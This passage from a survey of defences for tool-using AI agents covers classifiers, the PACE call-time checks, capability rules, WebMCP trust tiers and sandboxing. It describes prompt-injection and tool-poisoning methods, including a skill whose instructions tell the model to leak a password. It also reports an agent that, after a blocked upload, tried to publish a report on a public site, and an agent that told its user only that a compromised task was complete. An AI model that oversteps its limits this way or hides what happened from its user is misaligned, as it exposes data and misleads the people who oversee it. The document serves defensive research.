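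A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged calls. In Anthropic's early tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could have said immediately whether they consented. A good system would leave routine calls to the classifier and ask the user about dangerous ones where consent is unclear.

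The later results are better. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Its miss rate on attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

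### Two skills that pass the same review

A tool's reviewer can face a harder problem than inattention, because the deciding evidence may not exist yet. An admission check takes place before a tool becomes available, as a marketplace scan does. A call-time check takes place on each call, just before it runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, argue that admission checks can't always replace call-time checks. Their example is a mail skill in two versions:

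| | Harmless version | Leaking version |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Always calls `send_email(body)` | The same |
| Interface | One field for the text | The same |
| Instructions for the model | Fill in a fixed template | Copy a password from the context into the text |

A reviewer who examines only the code and interface sees the same evidence for both versions, so they have to give both the same verdict. If that verdict exempts outgoing mail from further checks, the leaking version can send out a password as soon as one appears in the conversation. To prevent this, the reviewer must keep the check on outgoing mail for both versions, even though one is harmless.

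A reviewer can tell the two apart here by reading their instructions, but an attacker can reword the instructions until the reviewer's method no longer works. "End with the reference code" could mean an order number in one conversation and an access code in another, and the reviewer can't see the conversations in which agents will use the skill.

The researchers prove a theorem along these lines, but it applies only if the review method gives a harmless version and a leaking version the same judgment, and if an attacker can create the conditions for the leak. It does not show that every review method has this weakness. It leaves out evidence about the publisher, and it doesn't apply if the code alone settles that no secret can get out, because a reviewer can then verify the code. The theorem limits how much a pass can justify, but admission checks are still useful because a reviewer who notices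 the password instruction can reject the skill.

### Checking each call against the request

PACE makes its decision just before a call, when the host has the actual arguments, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read. It turns the request into a set of permitted effects, with limits such as resource, arguments, budget and expiry time. It reads the request through a channel that tools and web pages can't write to, so injected text can't add permissions.

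Suppose the user asks the agent to email Friday's agenda to Dana. PACE's effect check compares what the call would do with what the user authorised, and would block a message to anyone else. Its path check traces where each argument came from, and is meant to catch a message to Dana that contains a password the agent has read. A third component adjusts how the host carries out its decisions, to avoid needless refusals.

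To measure what each contributes, the researchers ran the same 1,167 cases with every combination of the three components, using the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. The table shows results from four of the benchmarks. The last two columns give each benchmark's own measure of useful work.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Effect check only | Full PACE | Useful work, no defence | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
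| AgentDojo | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn | 25.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB | 41.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MSB | 24.8% | 4.5% | 0% | 48.3% | 62.0% |

The effect check provides most of the security. The path check alone also stopped every attack on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but only by blocking almost everything. Useful work fell to 13.6% on AgentDojo and to zero on AgentDyn.

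Even the full system halved useful work on AgentDyn. On the complete benchmarks, which contain a different mix of tasks, PACE reduced it by at most three percentage points. A host would need to measure the loss on its own tasks before relying on either figure.

PACE also reduced the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 86.9% to 2.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna on the complete version of MCPTox, the tool-poisoning benchmark by Wang and colleagues. In a smaller test, an automated attacker revised its attempts to get the agent to do something the user had not authorised. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. Zero successes on 30 targets is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

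The experiments used a more permissive version of PACE than the one covered by its strongest guarantees. Those guarantees also assume that the host has information about every effect a call can have. The copied Postmark tool breaks this assumption because the server added the hidden recipient after receiving an ordinary call, so PACE would have found nothing wrong when comparing that call with the user's request.

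PACE refuses any operation unless a schema describes its effects, so someone has to write a schema for an unfamiliar tool before the agent can use it. If the host copied the publisher's description into that schema, the check would depend on the text it was supposed to replace.

### One successful attack in 43

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) compared two defences on GPT-5.6 Terra against instructions hidden in emails, files and database entries. One was a fixed capability rule that gave the agent only the tools needed for the user's type of request. The other was a judge, a second model that compared each proposed call with the request.

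| Defence | Successful attacks, of 43 | Harmless tasks not completed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 (7.7%) |
| Check on arguments | 1 | 3 (5.8%) |
| Capability rule | 0 | 3 (5.8%) |
| Model judge | 1 | 6 (11.5%) |

Shaw counts the failures in the last column as false rejections, although four tasks failed even without a defence. The judge therefore added two failures and did not improve security. In the one successful attack, the agent told the user only that the task was complete.

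These results are too few to rank the defences. The capability rule's apparent advantage comes from a single attack, and Shaw's statistical test found no significant difference (*p* = 1.0). The 95% confidence interval for the attacks' true success rate runs from 0.4% to 12.1% without a defence and from 0% to 8.2% with the rule. For a perfect defence to show a significant advantage, at least six attacks would have to succeed against the undefended agent. At a rate of one in 43, six successes would take about 258 attacks per condition.

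Shaw did not test poisoned tool descriptions or let attackers adapt to the defences. But the capability rule has an advantage for unfamiliar tools that doesn't depend on this experiment. If a user asks only for the weather, the agent has no access to the email tool, so a poisoned weather description can't make the agent send mail. The rule doesn't prevent this if the request needs both tools.

A host can also combine rules with a model that judges unclear cases. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) first compares each call with patterns from earlier legitimate runs and a list of trusted values, then sends only the unclear cases to a model. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. A tool without earlier runs would probably produce more unclear cases, so the system would rely more on the model's judgment for tools the agent has never used.

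### Three trust tiers and a shared web page

A fixed rule can also fail because it relies on the wrong fact about a tool's source. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, studied WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Their system has the browser give each tool one of three labels:

| Tier | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Verified owner, and behaviour that matches the tool's declaration | Run directly |
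| Yellow | Verified owner, but the tool declares that it makes changes | Check its text first |
| Red | No valid owner, or behaviour that contradicts the declaration | Isolate or block |

The browser gives each script an unforgeable credential to prove that it owns the tools it registers. This stopped scripts from replacing or removing one another's tools. But an advertising script on a shopping page runs under the same origin as the shop's own code, so the browser treats both as part of the same site. A malicious advertising script can therefore register a tool and receive a valid credential. With labels alone, 71 of 80 attacks through tool descriptions succeeded, compared with 69 of 80 with no defence.

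Lee and colleagues then added a quarantine agent, a model that reads each tool's text but cannot call tools. No attack through a tool description succeeded, and only 2 of 80 attacks through tool results did. But an attacker who knew the quarantine agent's instructions got past it with 15 of 16 descriptions by relying on a tool name that suited the task. The researchers therefore recommend that no call run until the quarantine agent has checked everything the working agent will see, including tool names.

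### When someone else must decide

These results, together with the earlier cases, suggest four situations in which the working agent's judgment is not enough:

| Situation | Who should decide | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't see the important evidence | The organisation's security staff, or a reviewer they trust | The verified publisher, the company's own documentation, and the code or observed behaviour of the exact version |
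| Reading the metadata could compromise the agent | A fixed scanner, or a model with no tools and no private data | The whole entry, including names, and a short list of what the task needs |
| The loss would be large or irreversible | The person who would bear the loss or has authority to accept it | The exact effect, recipient and amount, the publisher, and whether anyone can undo it |
| The tool can change after approval | The host, on every call | The approved entry, the current one, the arguments and the user's request |

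The evidence against the copied Postmark tool was hidden from the agent, so nothing the agent saw looked wrong. If nobody can inspect a tool's code, as with a remote server, the reviewer has to decide whether the publisher's identity and limits on what the tool receives are enough to justify using it.

A host may have to keep a tool's metadata away from the agent, depending on the model. If the model often follows poisoned descriptions, as Amazon Nova Pro did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, an outside reader needs to read the metadata first. This may also be necessary for a more resistant model that has access to something valuable. The outside reader should return only a verdict from a fixed set, because a written summary could carry the hostile instruction into the agent's context.

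When a tool could cause a large loss, the agent may never have enough evidence beforehand to justify using it. If a harmless payment tool saves the user 1 unit and a harmful one would cost 9,999, the agent can tolerate at most a 0.01% chance of harm. Under the earlier assumptions about marketplace scanners, a tool that passed one of the best scanners still had a 0.04% chance of being harmful. The user may still accept the risk, but a spending limit set by the bank would help more than another warning because it would reduce the possible loss.

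A fingerprint of a tool's approved entry doesn't cover code that can change on a remote server, so the host still has to check each call.

The host can also limit the server by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A sandboxed local weather server can't open the user's files, even if its code is written to do so. Because the sandbox enforces permissions, a server that requests only a few is limited to those few, as an app is on a phone. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access weakens the isolation. A sandbox also can't protect data that the agent deliberately sends to the tool.

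A model should not set these limits from metadata alone. Yan tested a classifier that read each tool's name, description and input schema to decide which of the user's rules applied. When a rule prohibited one kind of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. These tools had ordinary descriptions that weren't written to deceive, and a malicious publisher would word a description to make that error more likely.

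### Delay, refused work and habit

Automatic checks take little time. ConLeash added 8.2 milliseconds per step, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of only a small effect on cost and delay. People are much slower. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, 100 prompts would take around 13 minutes. A proper review of a tool's code takes far longer, but an organisation can do it once and share the result.

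Automatic checks also refuse some legitimate work. At a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls would have about two blocked. When Claude Code blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason so the agent can try another approach. It stops for the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These measures reduce the harm from wrong blocks, but the agent's new approach can be worse than its first. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode blocked. A host that refuses an unfamiliar tool should therefore apply the same checks to its replacement.

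Human approval also becomes less reliable the more often a host asks for it, because users who keep approving harmless calls get into the habit of saying yes. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had either bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.
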